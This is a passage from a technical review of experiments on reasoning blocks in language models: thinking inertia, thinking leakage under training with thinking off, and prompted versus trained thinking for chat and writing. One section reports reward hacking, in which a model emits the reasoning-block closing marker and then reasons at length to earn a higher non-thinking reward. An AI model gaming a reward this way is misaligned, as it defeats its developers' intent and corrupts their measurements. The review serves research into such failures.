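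σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the true difference between the arms. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With σ at 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per arm, and detecting 3.2 points would take about 40. This σ is a rough estimate from three runs of supervised fine-tuning, so the numbers for reinforcement learning on chat could be quite different. Still, a single run per arm is weak evidence for a difference of a few points.

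Testing also adds noise. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine fixed models with 20 seeds each on mathematics benchmarks. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and scores varied most on tests of 30 or 40 problems. They recommend averaging at least 10 test runs, which makes one trained model's score more precise but doesn't show how a second training run would turn out. The crossed design tests the same weights with and without a block, which cancels much of the random variation from training, whereas comparing two separately trained models does not.

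### Reasoning that survives the switch

All of these controls assume that an arm without a block doesn't reason. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by examining what models write before their final answer when thinking is off.

The study used three measures. The empty-thinking rate is the share of outputs that contain a final answer and nothing else of substance. Question–pre-answer relevance is how closely the text before the answer relates to the question, as measured by an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. The explicit inference rate is the share of outputs in which a judge model, GPT-5.5, finds a reasoning step, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. Restating the question doesn't count. The judge received only the question and the text before the answer.

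The six models were three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. The questions called for three types of answer, with two benchmarks for each: yes or no, multiple choice, and open-ended. Lei and colleagues compared six interventions:

- thinking on
- thinking off
- thinking off, with the instruction "Think step by step"
- thinking off, with permission for a very short lead-in but no explanation
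- thinking off, with a strict instruction to give the final answer without any reasoning
- thinking off, with the words "The answer is" already written at the start of the model's output

The last of these covered only the Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Thinking in Gemini-3-Flash could be reduced to a minimum but not turned off.

Turning thinking off worked fairly well for yes-or-no questions and hardly at all for open-ended ones. These are the explicit inference rates across all six models:

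| Answer type | Thinking off | Thinking off, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash still made explicit inferences in 99.9% of its open-ended responses with thinking disabled. Lei and colleagues call this "thinking inertia". They asked Qwen3-32B for the area of a rectangle whose length is twice its width. With thinking off, it set up an equation, found a width of 5 and a length of 10, and then answered 50. It did much the same under the strict instruction.

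On open-ended questions, the strict instruction raised the average empty-thinking rate from almost zero to about 40% in the five models that could turn thinking off completely, and lowered their average accuracy by about 15 points. The models varied widely. GPT-5.4 almost always complied, and its accuracy fell by 22.7 points on one benchmark and 28.5 on the other. Qwen3-4B and the largest Qwen3 model almost never complied; they kept reasoning and lost almost no accuracy.

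Starting the output with "The answer is" had an even more severe effect. In the four models tested, average accuracy on open-ended questions dropped from 83.78% to 32.76%. Some models gave an answer, then reasoned about it and corrected themselves.

The type of answer a question calls for affects how often a model gives only an answer, even when the underlying question stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers as yes-or-no and open-ended questions, then tested Qwen3-32B on all three versions with thinking off. The model gave only an answer to 10.5% of the original questions, 62.5% of the yes-or-no versions and none of the open-ended ones.

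The measurements look solid. Five people labeled a sample of 600 outputs and agreed with GPT-5.5 on explicit inference 98.8% of the time, and a second judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, found nearly the same rates. The accuracy scores with thinking on are a less reliable baseline. Qwen3-4B scored 55.3% on one mathematics benchmark with thinking on and 69.1% with it off, but its outputs were limited to 4,096 tokens, which may have cut off many of the longer attempts.

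Earlier papers reported similar behavior. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes models that resumed thinking after being told to skip it, and *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) built a training method around this tendency. Reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency through thinking leakage, which *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes.

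In an arm labeled "no thinking", the model may therefore have moved its reasoning into the reply. If so, the experiment compares reasoning in two places, and the gap between the arms will probably understate what reasoning contributes. In their grid world, Hanna and Corrado could mask the signals that served as thoughts so that the agent could not output them. A language model has no separate set of thinking tokens to mask, because it reasons and replies in the same words.

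### When the reply has no final answer

Both open-ended benchmarks in *Thinking Inertia* consist of mathematics problems, where models need intermediate steps, so the 99.69% figure can't be applied to conversation. Lei and colleagues also didn't test multi-turn conversations. Reasoning is harder to find in conversation because there is no final answer to separate it from.

Suppose a model without a reasoning block replies to the birthday message: "You said she didn't even text, so I'm guessing the silence hurt more than a missed party would have. Did the rest of the day go all right?" The first sentence makes an inference from the user's words, much like the one in the invented reasoning block. It is also the part that shows the user that someone was listening. An instruction not to explain or reason might remove that sentence and leave only the question.

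The empty-thinking rate doesn't apply to this reply, because the whole reply is the answer. Any attentive reply would score high on relevance. A judge could still count inferences about the user to see whether one arm makes more of them, but couldn't determine whether the inference prepared the rest of the reply or was simply part of the comfort. Some leftover reasoning is easier to spot, such as a sentence written about the user instead of to them: "The user seems hurt, so I should avoid advice."

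This limits what an ablation on conversation can prove. If both arms do equally well, a separate block adds nothing to what the model can already do within its reply, but reasoning may still matter. If the arm with the block does better, this may be partly because the block is private. For example, the thought "Saying she was busy would sound like taking her side" is useful to the model but awkward to tell the user. A model without a block has to leave such thoughts out or risk a lower reward for writing them.

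### A checklist for social tasks

1. Start both arms from the same weights and the same warm-start replies.
2. Use one template, with a format reward in both arms, and change only the request for a block.
3. Give replies the same token limit in both arms, and report how many blocks were cut off.
4. Test every trained model with and without a block.
5. Read samples from both arms, looking for empty blocks in one and for reasoning inside the replies of the other.
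6. Hide the block and the name of the arm from the judge, report reply lengths, and have people check some of the ratings.
7. Choose the number of training runs from the spread between pilot runs, and report every run.

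## How training in one mode changes the other

An ablation of a hybrid model can be unfair even if both arms start from the same weights. In Qwen3, the prompts for the two modes differ only by the four tokens of the empty block, so training in one mode also changes the weights used in the other. Training with thinking off may teach the model to reply better without reasoning, or it may just cause thinking leakage, in which the model's earlier reasoning reappears outside the block. Leakage adds to thinking inertia, which hybrid models show before any such training.

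### Training Qwen3 with thinking off

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, published in October 2026, provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B on mathematics problems, always in non-thinking mode, and rewarded only correct final answers. They tested the models on 90 AIME problems, with two outputs per problem.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy with thinking off from 0.17 to 0.43. This was less than half the gain from turning thinking on in the original model, which then scores 0.74. But the trained model used fewer tokens, about 7,200 per output compared with 16,000 or more in thinking mode.

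The researchers then measured how much the trained models resembled the originals in thinking mode. The simplest measure was a count of reflection words and phrases, such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me check".

The second measure, the think win rate, uses the original model as a judge. For each token of an output, it compares the probability that the original model gives that token in thinking mode with the probability it gives in non-thinking mode. The output's score is the average difference in log probability:

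s(y) = (1/n) × Σ [ log p₀(yₜ | x_think, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | x_no, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

Here p₀ is the original model's probability, n is the number of tokens, x_think is the prompt with an open reasoning block at the end, and x_no is the prompt with an empty block. The think win rate is the chance that an output scores higher than one of the original model's own non-thinking outputs, with ties counting as half. The rate is therefore 50% before training, and text from real reasoning blocks reaches 100%. Because the measure only ranks outputs, a small but consistent change can produce a high win rate.

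The third measure looks inside the model, at its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The researchers had the original and trained models read the same text. Let v be the difference between the original model's average activations in thinking and non-thinking mode, and δ the change that training made to the activations in non-thinking mode. The activation shift is:

α = (δ · v) / (v · v)

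An α of 0 means no movement toward thinking mode, and an α of 1 means movement equal to the full gap between the modes. Both models process the same text, so the trained model's longer outputs can't explain the shift.

All three sizes moved toward thinking mode, the largest model most of all:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per output | 2,700 → 7,200 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,500 → 4,700 |
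| Reflection words per output | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
| Think win rate | 50% → 94% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 84% |
| Activation shift (α) | 0 → 0.56 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.21 |

### Does leakage cause the gain?

A model could learn new ways of solving problems that only look like its old thinking mode. The researchers tested this by intervening on the weights, activations and attention heads.

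If training changes the weights from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, using W₀ + cΔW with c above 1 exaggerates that change. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy peaked at 0.72 when c was 3, below the 0.74 of thinking mode. At c = 5, accuracy dropped to 0.42, and only about a third of the outputs finished within the token limit.

The exaggerated models also began to write the marker that closes a reasoning block, although the template had already closed the block and the reward didn't depend on the marker. At c = 3, the marker appeared in about half of the outputs, while the original model never wrote it in 1,260 non-thinking outputs. Across all the exaggerated models, it typically came 91% of the way through the output, compared with 92% in thinking mode. A return to thinking mode would explain the stray marker, but new problem-solving skills wouldn't. However, the researchers chose the values of c on the same 90 problems,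 and the exaggerated models are far from anything that training produced.

The second intervention worked on the trained 8B model itself. At each layer, the researchers used the original model to find eight directions that capture how its activations differ between the two modes. While the trained model wrote its answers, the original model read the same tokens, and the researchers replaced the trained model's activations along those eight directions with the original's. They also did the reverse, and repeated both exchanges with control directions:

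| Directions exchanged | Share of the gain removed from the trained model | Share of the gain transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the modes | 75% | 50% |
| Largest general variation in activations | 22% | 25% |
| Random | −3% | 10% |

This is the best evidence that leakage caused much of the gain, and the researchers chose the number of directions and the layers before seeing any AIME results. The percentages are based on fairly small counts, though. Out of 180 outputs, the original model got 34 right and the trained model got 74. The exchange reduced the trained model's total to 44, removing 30 of its 40 extra correct answers.

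The third intervention targeted attention heads, which let a model use earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Most heads in Qwen3 attend very little to the empty block. When the researchers blocked attention to it in the 5% of heads that attend to it most, the original 8B model's α rose to 0.78. Blocking it in a random 5% of heads raised α to only 0.03. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the trained model into the original. One head, among the top 0.2% for attention to the empty block, reproduced 44% of the activation shift.

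Training therefore seems to act partly through the heads that keep the model in non-thinking mode. This third test measured activations on fixed text, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how many correct answers depend on those heads.

### Why a reward for correct answers brings thinking back

The reward had no term for thinking. To find the source of the pressure toward thinking-like outputs, the researchers sampled 20 outputs from the original 8B model for each of 256 training questions and divided them into groups of five, as GRPO does. Within these groups, correct outputs had a think win rate 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points higher than wrong ones. Training that reinforces correct answers therefore also reinforces resemblance to thinking mode, as the Price equation predicts, although this resemblance may also help produce the correct answers.

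A single training step on these outputs raised α by 0.0075. When the researchers shuffled the advantages within each group, α fell by 0.0022, and when they reinforced every output equally, it rose by only 0.0006. So the push toward thinking depended on which outputs received the reward. The test covered only one step from the original weights, so it doesn't establish whether this push stayed the same throughout training.

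Outputs with larger advantages were also more thinking-like. When only one output in a group of five was correct, it had an advantage of 1.79, and the think win rate for such outputs was 57.8%. When four of the five were correct, each correct output had an advantage of 0.45, and the think win rate was 40.5%. But the two cases involve different questions, and harder questions may need more thinking.

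### How far the finding extends

The study covers only mathematics and one model family, and its interventions on weights and activations used only the 8B model. Much of the activation change lies outside the think direction, v. For Qwen3-8B, the part along v was 0.56 times the length of v, and the part perpendicular to v was 0.58 times that length.

The trained model also did better than its use of reflection words alone would predict. When the researchers pushed the original model's activations toward thinking mode until it used about as many reflection words as the trained model, it scored 0.29, compared with the trained model's 0.43. Training may have taught the model to reason more efficiently as well as to reason more.

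*Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) extends the finding to another model family and other training methods. The study tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B after non-thinking training with GRPO, supervised fine-tuning or self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Liu and Honavar also calculated the average difference between each original model's activations in thinking and non-thinking modes. Adding this difference to the original model's activations reproduced 92% to 110% of the best trained version's gain in accuracy.

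Liu and Honavar then took nine trained versions that had improved and reversed their movement along this direction, which removed 42% to 79% of the gain. The same correction raised accuracy in two versions that had become less accurate and moved away from thinking mode, so the losses in the other nine were probably not just damage from altering the model. They also used only competition mathematics, and they caution that the remaining gain may include leakage that a single direction misses.

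Leakage can also come from the teacher rather than the reward. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* examined a method that trains a model with thinking off to match the predictions it makes when thinking is on and it can see a reference solution. The solution barely changed those predictions, and most of the improvement came from copying thinking-mode behavior.

### When training breaks the thinking mode

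Training with thinking off can also damage the thinking mode. In *OraclePhys*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to read a description of a steel frame and rank its stories by how far each would deform under a sideways load. The training examples contained answers without reasoning. When they later asked the model to reason before answering, every output reached the token limit without closing its reasoning block.

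They repaired it by fine-tuning on 4,000 short rationales generated by a program. Each rationale listed some evidence, named the story that deforms most and gave the ranking. The model then closed its reasoning block after about 170 tokens. But the fine-tuning also reduced the share of test frames on which the model picked the right story with thinking off, from 0.747 to 0.673.

Li and colleagues next trained the repaired model using reinforcement learning with thinking, and gave the unrepaired model the same amount of reinforcement learning without thinking. The scores were 0.707 with thinking (106 of 150 answers correct) and 0.760 without (114 of 150). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

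This is weak evidence against thinking, because the two runs started from different models. The gap of 0.053 is smaller than the 0.074 lost in the repair, so the repair alone could explain it. Including examples with reasoning in the original fine-tuning might have kept the thinking mode working and made the repair unnecessary.

The effect on the thinking mode probably depends on the type of training. When Liu and Honavar trained Qwen3-8B models with GRPO, non-thinking activations moved by 53% to 66% of the original gap between the modes, and thinking activations by only 6% to 10%. GRPO thus left the thinking mode largely intact, whereas in *OraclePhys*, supervised fine-tuning on bare answers made it unusable.

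### When a model is paid not to think

Some developers train a model to decide when to think. To save tokens, they reward a correct answer more if the model reached it without thinking. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this leads to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developers wanted.

The software counts an output as non-thinking if it begins with the closing marker, which leaves the reasoning block empty. A model can write that marker, then reason at length and still receive the higher reward. In an early stage of AutoThink, a method with no safeguard against this, "non-thinking" outputs on AIME problems averaged 10,845 tokens, nearly as many as the 11,976 in thinking outputs.

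A token limit on non-thinking outputs would seem to solve this, and *AdaptThink* uses one. But a single limit for all questions works poorly, because a direct solution to a hard problem can be longer than the reasoning on an easy one. Gan and colleagues instead set a limit for each question. They sample several outputs, take those that used thinking, and measure the average length of the part after the reasoning block. The limit is twice that average, or 1,000 tokens if none of the outputs used thinking. The rewards are:

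| Output | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking, within the limit | 2 | −1 |
| Non-thinking, over the limit | −2 | −2 |

With this reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model used less than half as many tokens as before, and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.0% to 41.0%. Its non-thinking outputs averaged 837 tokens, and on every benchmark, fewer than 10% of them contained words such as "wait". But the model rarely skipped thinking on hard problems, doing so in 1.7% of outputs on the 2024 AIME.

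The method would be less effective in conversation. The better reply to the birthday message has 19 words, so the limit would be about 38. Moving the whole 39-word reasoning block into the reply would break the limit, but adding one ten-word thought from it would not. The limit would also penalize replies that are long for good reasons, such as when a user wants to talk something through.

### Choosing a model to start from

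A hybrid model "trained without thinking" may still reason, because the phrase describes only the template. This leakage can improve the non-thinking arm and so hide a benefit of reasoning. A low score with thinking may only reflect damage to the thinking mode from earlier fine-tuning.

One solution is to start from an instruct model, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, that has never had a thinking mode. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, show how much difference this can make. They fine-tuned one Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 mathematics examples without reasoning, and another copy on 80,000 examples that mixed both kinds. They then tested both with thinking off on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems:

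| Training examples | Accuracy | Tokens per output | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning only | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| With and without reasoning | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 in total |

The second model scored 24 points higher, but its outputs were nearly seven times as long, even though both models were supposed to answer directly. On the much harder AIME problems, its outputs were only about 1.5 times as long and contained a single reflection word in total, so the amount of leakage also depends on the task.

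Giving each mode separate weights also reduces leakage. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each mode its own feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and shared the rest of the model between them. With thinking off, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model modified this way wrote 0.35 reflection words per AIME answer, compared with 6.01 for an ordinary model after similar fine-tuning.

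A model with "instruct" in its name may already have been trained in a thinking mode. *Path-Lock Expert* points out that Qwen3-4B-Instruct is a non-thinking release built from a hybrid model. It averages 9,932 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 1,729 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may still write out its working, but it has no separate thinking mode for training to bring back. In *RLVER*, Wang and colleagues started from an instruct model of this older kind, which makes their comparison of emotional support with and without a reasoning block easier to interpret. However, such a model has to learn to use the block during the experiment, so a short run may underestimate how much a model already trained to reason could gain.

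No published study appears to have measured thinking leakage on conversational tasks. The closest is *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), which describes a small hybrid model trained on general queries, mostly with thinking off. A reward model penalized repetition and replies that failed to end properly. The effect carried over to thinking mode, where the model's reasoning became less repetitive, but the report does not describe reasoning leaking into replies.

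Leakage could be weaker in conversation than in mathematics, or even reverse. In mathematics, outputs that resemble thinking are more often correct, so the reward favors them. In conversation, a user simulator might give a low score to a reply that stops to say "wait, actually", and training would then push the model away from visible reasoning.

Researchers who have to use a hybrid model can check for this by testing both modes before and after training and calculating the think win rate of the replies. The calculation uses the original model's probabilities and doesn't require correct answers. Counting reflection words would be less useful, because a sympathetic reply can contain reasoning without words like "hmm".

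## Prompted and trained thinking in general chat and writing

Telling a chat model to think before it replies can make its replies worse, even where training it to think makes them better. Two studies measured both effects on everyday requests, such as drafting an email or writing a poem.

Most of the scores come from judge models. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 user prompts, and the judge compares each reply with one from an older GPT-4 model. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge prefers the tested model's reply, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard works similarly with 500 harder prompts. WildBench uses 1,024 requests from real users, each with its own checklist. Its scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means about as good as GPT-4's reply.

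### Thought Preference Optimization

In October 2024, the month after OpenAI released o1, *Thinking LLMs* introduced Thought Preference Optimization (TPO). The researchers, from Meta and two universities, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to reply directly.

They wrote two thought prompts. The generic one let the model write down its thought process in any form, while the specific one required a draft reply and an evaluation of the draft. Each round of training then had four steps:

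1. The model writes eight outputs for each instruction, each with a thought and a reply.
2. A judge scores the replies without seeing the thoughts.
3. The outputs with the best and worst replies form a preference pair, thoughts included.
4. An algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one.

Each round used 5,000 new instructions. The researchers trained a direct baseline with the same judge, instructions and algorithm, but without thoughts. These are the AlpacaEval scores:

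| Rounds of training | Direct | Generic thought prompt | Specific thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9 | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 37.6 | 32.8 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| 3 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

The top row shows prompted thinking, which lowered the model's score by 7.6 points with the generic prompt and 8.5 with the specific one. After two rounds of training, both thinking models were ahead. The paper's headline result compares each method's best score, which was 52.5 for thinking after three rounds and 48.4 for direct replies after four. At the same round, thinking leads by 7.3 points after three rounds and 2.4 after four.

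On Arena-Hard, prompting the model to think lowered its score from 20.6 to 14.1. After training, the best thinking model scored 37.3 and the best direct model 33.0, but this gain depended on the prompt and the judge. With the generic prompt and the same judge and instructions, the thinking model scored below the direct baseline in every round. With a different judge during training, it finished at 24.3, compared with 33.2 for its baseline.

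The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the two models' replies in 20 categories, with 200 instructions in each. Thinking brought large gains in language and translation, marketing, health, research, and mathematics. On AlpacaEval's own prompts, the thinking model did well in music and art, entertainment, and cooking. The ranking of the categories varied a lot with the judge and the thought prompt. Mathematics, reasoning, and language and translation were among the few categories that improved consistently, so the evidence for gains in marketing or health is weaker than the evidence for an overall gain.

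A judge's preference also differs from accuracy. On GSM8K, where each problem has a known answer, the model trained with the specific prompt solved 70.6% of the problems, while a direct model trained on other instructions solved 77.6%. Only 2.2% of the training instructions involved mathematics.

### A matched comparison with reinforcement learning

In September 2025, Bhaskar and colleagues published a larger comparison. Their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), uses a reward model to score only the reply. When they scored the reasoning block as well, the average over seven benchmarks dropped from 42.1 to 36.4.

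The training prompts were about 7,500 requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The reward model had 8 billion parameters. GRPO compared eight outputs for each prompt. The starting models were the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

These models did not naturally write a reasoning block, so most runs began with a warm start. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a plan and a reply for each of about 6,000 other prompts. Google doesn't reveal Gemini's own reasoning, so Gemini wrote simulated plans on request. The thinking arm learned from the plans and replies, while the other arm learned from only the replies and then went through the same reinforcement learning without a reasoning block.

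The table shows results after GRPO, first without thinking and then with it. The chat average combines WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and a newer version of Arena-Hard. PopQA tests factual knowledge, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions.

| Starting model | Chat average | Creative writing | PopQA | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 → 35.4 | 84.2 → 80.9 | 24.5 → 30.3 | 61.2 → 61.7 |
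| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 → 34.7 | 60.9 → 65.7 | 24.4 → 22.8 | 72.8 → 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 → 44.0 | 83.6 → 84.3 | 31.8 → 34.0 | 71.7 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 → 39.2 | 72.6 → 75.6 | 21.9 → 22.5 | 73.1 → 71.5 |

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained with PPO and DPO, and they repeated all three algorithms on the base models without a warm start, for a total of 18 pairs of runs. The thinking model had the higher chat average in 17 pairs and tied in the other. A gap of three or four points between two single runs would be weak evidence, so this consistency matters, although the pairs are not fully independent because they share the same prompts and reward model. The thinking model also had the higher chat average when the researchers switched to either of two other reward models, or had GPT-4.1-mini write the warm-start data.

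It is less clear which stage of training produced the advantage. This table shows how far the thinking arm led on the chat average before and after GRPO:

| Starting model | Lead after warm start | Lead after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.0 | 7.4 |

In the two base models, imitating Gemini's plans was enough to produce thinking's entire lead. Reinforcement learning reduced the lead in these models but widened it in the instruct models. It can also create a lead without a warm start. The base models initially scored about the same under either template, but after GRPO alone, thinking led by 5.8 points in Llama and 5.5 in Qwen.

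### What the thinking models lost

The Llama base model's drop in creative writing, from 84.2 to 80.9, depended on the training algorithm. With PPO, the thinking version scored higher than the direct version, 81.9 to 71.3. The loss on MMLU-Redux was more consistent. Both warm-started Qwen models scored lower with thinking under all three algorithms, although one of the six differences was only 0.1 points.

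Thinking did not reliably help with mathematics either. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 50.6 after GRPO without thinking and 45.2 with it. The model trained without thinking could still reason by writing out its working in the reply. Training had rewarded the thinking model's blocks mostly for improving chat replies, which apparently did not make them useful for calculation.

### A larger model that only received a prompt

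Perhaps a capable enough model could get the same benefit from an instruction. To check this, Bhaskar and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan its response between markers before replying, and compared it with their models trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, direct | 42.0 | 16.3 | 59.4 |
| 70B, prompted to think | 21.8 | −14.5 | 54.8 |
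| 8B, trained without thinking | 46.7 | 33.2 | 84.2 |
| 8B, trained with thinking | 52.3 | 38.1 | 80.9 |

The instruction cut the 70B model's AlpacaEval score by about half. The researchers tested only one wording, and a better prompt might lower the score less. But TPO's two prompts also lowered scores, including the specific one, which gave the model detailed guidance on what to write.

According to *Thinking LLMs*, instruct models do worse when asked to think because they have been trained extensively to reply directly and never to reply after a thought. Base models, which lack this training, fit the explanation, since they lost very little when Bhaskar and colleagues asked them to think. However, their scores were already so low that they had little to lose.

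The instruction to think may also change what a model puts in its reply. In the TPO study, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies averaged 2,878 characters when it answered directly, 1,717 with the generic thought prompt, and 1,300 with the specific one. Some of the useful material may have stayed in the thought, where neither the user nor the judge could see it.

### Reasoning learned on mathematics

Many models have learned to reason by training on mathematics rather than chat. Bhaskar and colleagues tested four such models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models' averages across the chat and creative writing benchmarks ranged from 8.2 to 37.4, compared with 42.4 to 54.1 for the four warm-started RLMT models.

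These models differ in many ways besides the subject of their training, but a second experiment started every run from the same model. That model, a warm-started Llama with thinking, scored 29.7 on AlpacaEval. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone left the score at 28.5, while the same number of steps on chat raised it to 52.3. An equal mixture of mathematics and chat raised it to 39.0 and also produced most of the improvement in mathematics.

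Mathematics and chat training usually differ in both their prompts and their rewards. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the two by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time:

| Prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 4.3 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics | Correct answer | 29.9 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 34.3 | 78.8 |
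| Chat | Reward model | 61.2 | 79.2 |

Using a reward model on mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Most of the gain also required chat prompts, which improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. Yin and colleagues did not compare models with and without a reasoning block, so their results can help in choosing what to train on but do not show whether the reasoning block helps.

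The order of training also matters. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the RLMT recipe for the chat stage of their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B. A model trained on mathematics and then on chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than one trained only on chat. A model trained in the reverse order scored only 1.3 points lower on mathematics than one trained only on mathematics. They observed that chat training makes a model's outputs more varied, while mathematics training makes them less varied, which leaves later training fewer alternatives to reward.

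### What trained models write in the block

Bhaskar and colleagues examined how reinforcement learning had changed the plans of their best model, which was based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had GPT-4.1-mini list the traits that seemed to differ between the reasoning before and after training, then judge which version showed each trait more strongly across WildBench's 1,024 prompts.

After the warm start, the model typically laid out sections and subsections in order and worked through a checklist. After reinforcement learning, it first listed the request's constraints and possible subtopics, grouped these into themes, and then planned the details. It also went back and revised earlier parts of the plan. When asked for a series of tweets, for example, it noted the user's requirements, planned the sequence, checked the plan against the requirements and listed corrections.

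The researchers point out that good writers have these habits. But the comparison doesn't show that the new habits caused the better replies. The habits may only have accompanied something else that raised the reward.

There is better evidence that the trained model depends on having a block of adequate length. The Llama-3.1-8B thinking model used about 260 tokens of thinking on average. The researchers forced the block to close before 128 tokens, or added a request to re-analyze the plan whenever the model stopped before about 512:

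| Thinking | Chat average | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Under 128 tokens | 27.2 | 73.3 |
| Unrestricted, about 260 tokens | 35.4 | 80.9 |
| Over 512 tokens | 37.5 | 82.7 |

With the short limit, the model did worse than the model trained without thinking, which had a chat average of 32.1. At least part of the benefit therefore arises while the model is replying. But the short limit cuts plans off midway, so this test doesn't show how much planning a reply needs.

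Thoughts became shorter during TPO training, from 815 to 314 characters with the generic prompt and from 2,125 to 1,494 with the specific one. In RLMT without a warm start, the Llama model's reasoning blocks and replies both grew longer. Both methods improved chat scores, so the improvement does not require longer thinking.

### Long-form writing

Planning should matter most in long texts, where a model has to maintain structure over thousands of words. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LongWriter-Zero* with Qwen2.5-32B, a base model about four times the size of those in RLMT. They applied GRPO without a warm start, once with a think-then-say template and once with a direct-answer template. The reward combined scores for writing quality, length, and correct format without repetition.

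The thinking run began with writing scores close to zero because the model first had to learn the format, but it finished with higher scores than the direct run. Its reasoning blocks grew longer during training and then leveled off. Wu and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, extra planning amounts to writing the text twice.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the benchmark:

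| Model | Arena-Write (Elo) | WritingBench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without thinking | 668 | 8.04 |
| Trained with thinking | 1221 | 8.12 |
| Trained with thinking, after extra pretraining on books and reports | 1447 | 8.69 |

Elo is a rating calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. On the usual scale, a gap of 553 points means the thinking model should win about 96% of direct comparisons. On WritingBench, the same two models are only 0.08 points apart.

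Wu and colleagues created Arena-Write themselves. It has 100 prompts, 40% of which call for more than 2,000 words, and its judge's scores depend partly on whether the reply is as long as the user would expect. The thinking run also earned higher length scores during training, so much of its lead on Arena-Write may come from writing the right amount. That helps someone who asked for a 3,000-word report but would do nothing for a short conversation. WritingBench is scored by a fairly small model, and Wu and colleagues warn that certain words or sentences may be able to inflate the scores.

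Besides requiring a reasoning block, the thinking template included instructions to consider style, tone and audience, explore several approaches, and refine the work. The direct template contained only a request for the final text. Some of the gap may come from those extra instructions.

### Planning long pieces and writing short ones directly

If planning helps mainly with structure, a model could skip it for short texts. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to plan stories and reports but to write greetings, poems and slogans without planning. They argue that planning makes short pieces rigid and predictable.

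The training reward largely dictates this choice. An output earns 2 points if a judge model prefers it to another output for the same prompt, and loses 2 if not. It loses 5 points if it plans a short piece or fails to plan a long one. A greeting that wins its comparison but contains a plan therefore gets −3, less than the −2 for a direct greeting that loses. (A separate penalty applies to texts of the wrong length.)

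After training, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the intended mode for 91.4% of test prompts, up from 74.5%. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the rate fell from 64.7% to 56.8%. Wei and colleagues had already decided which tasks needed planning, and the penalty taught the models to follow that decision, but they describe the larger models' choices as an emergent ability to judge which tasks need planning.

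Their own results also cast doubt on the idea that thinking harms short texts. These are the percentages of Chinese greetings that received an excellent rating:

| Model | Non-thinking mode | Thinking mode | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.4% | 64.2% | 90.0% |
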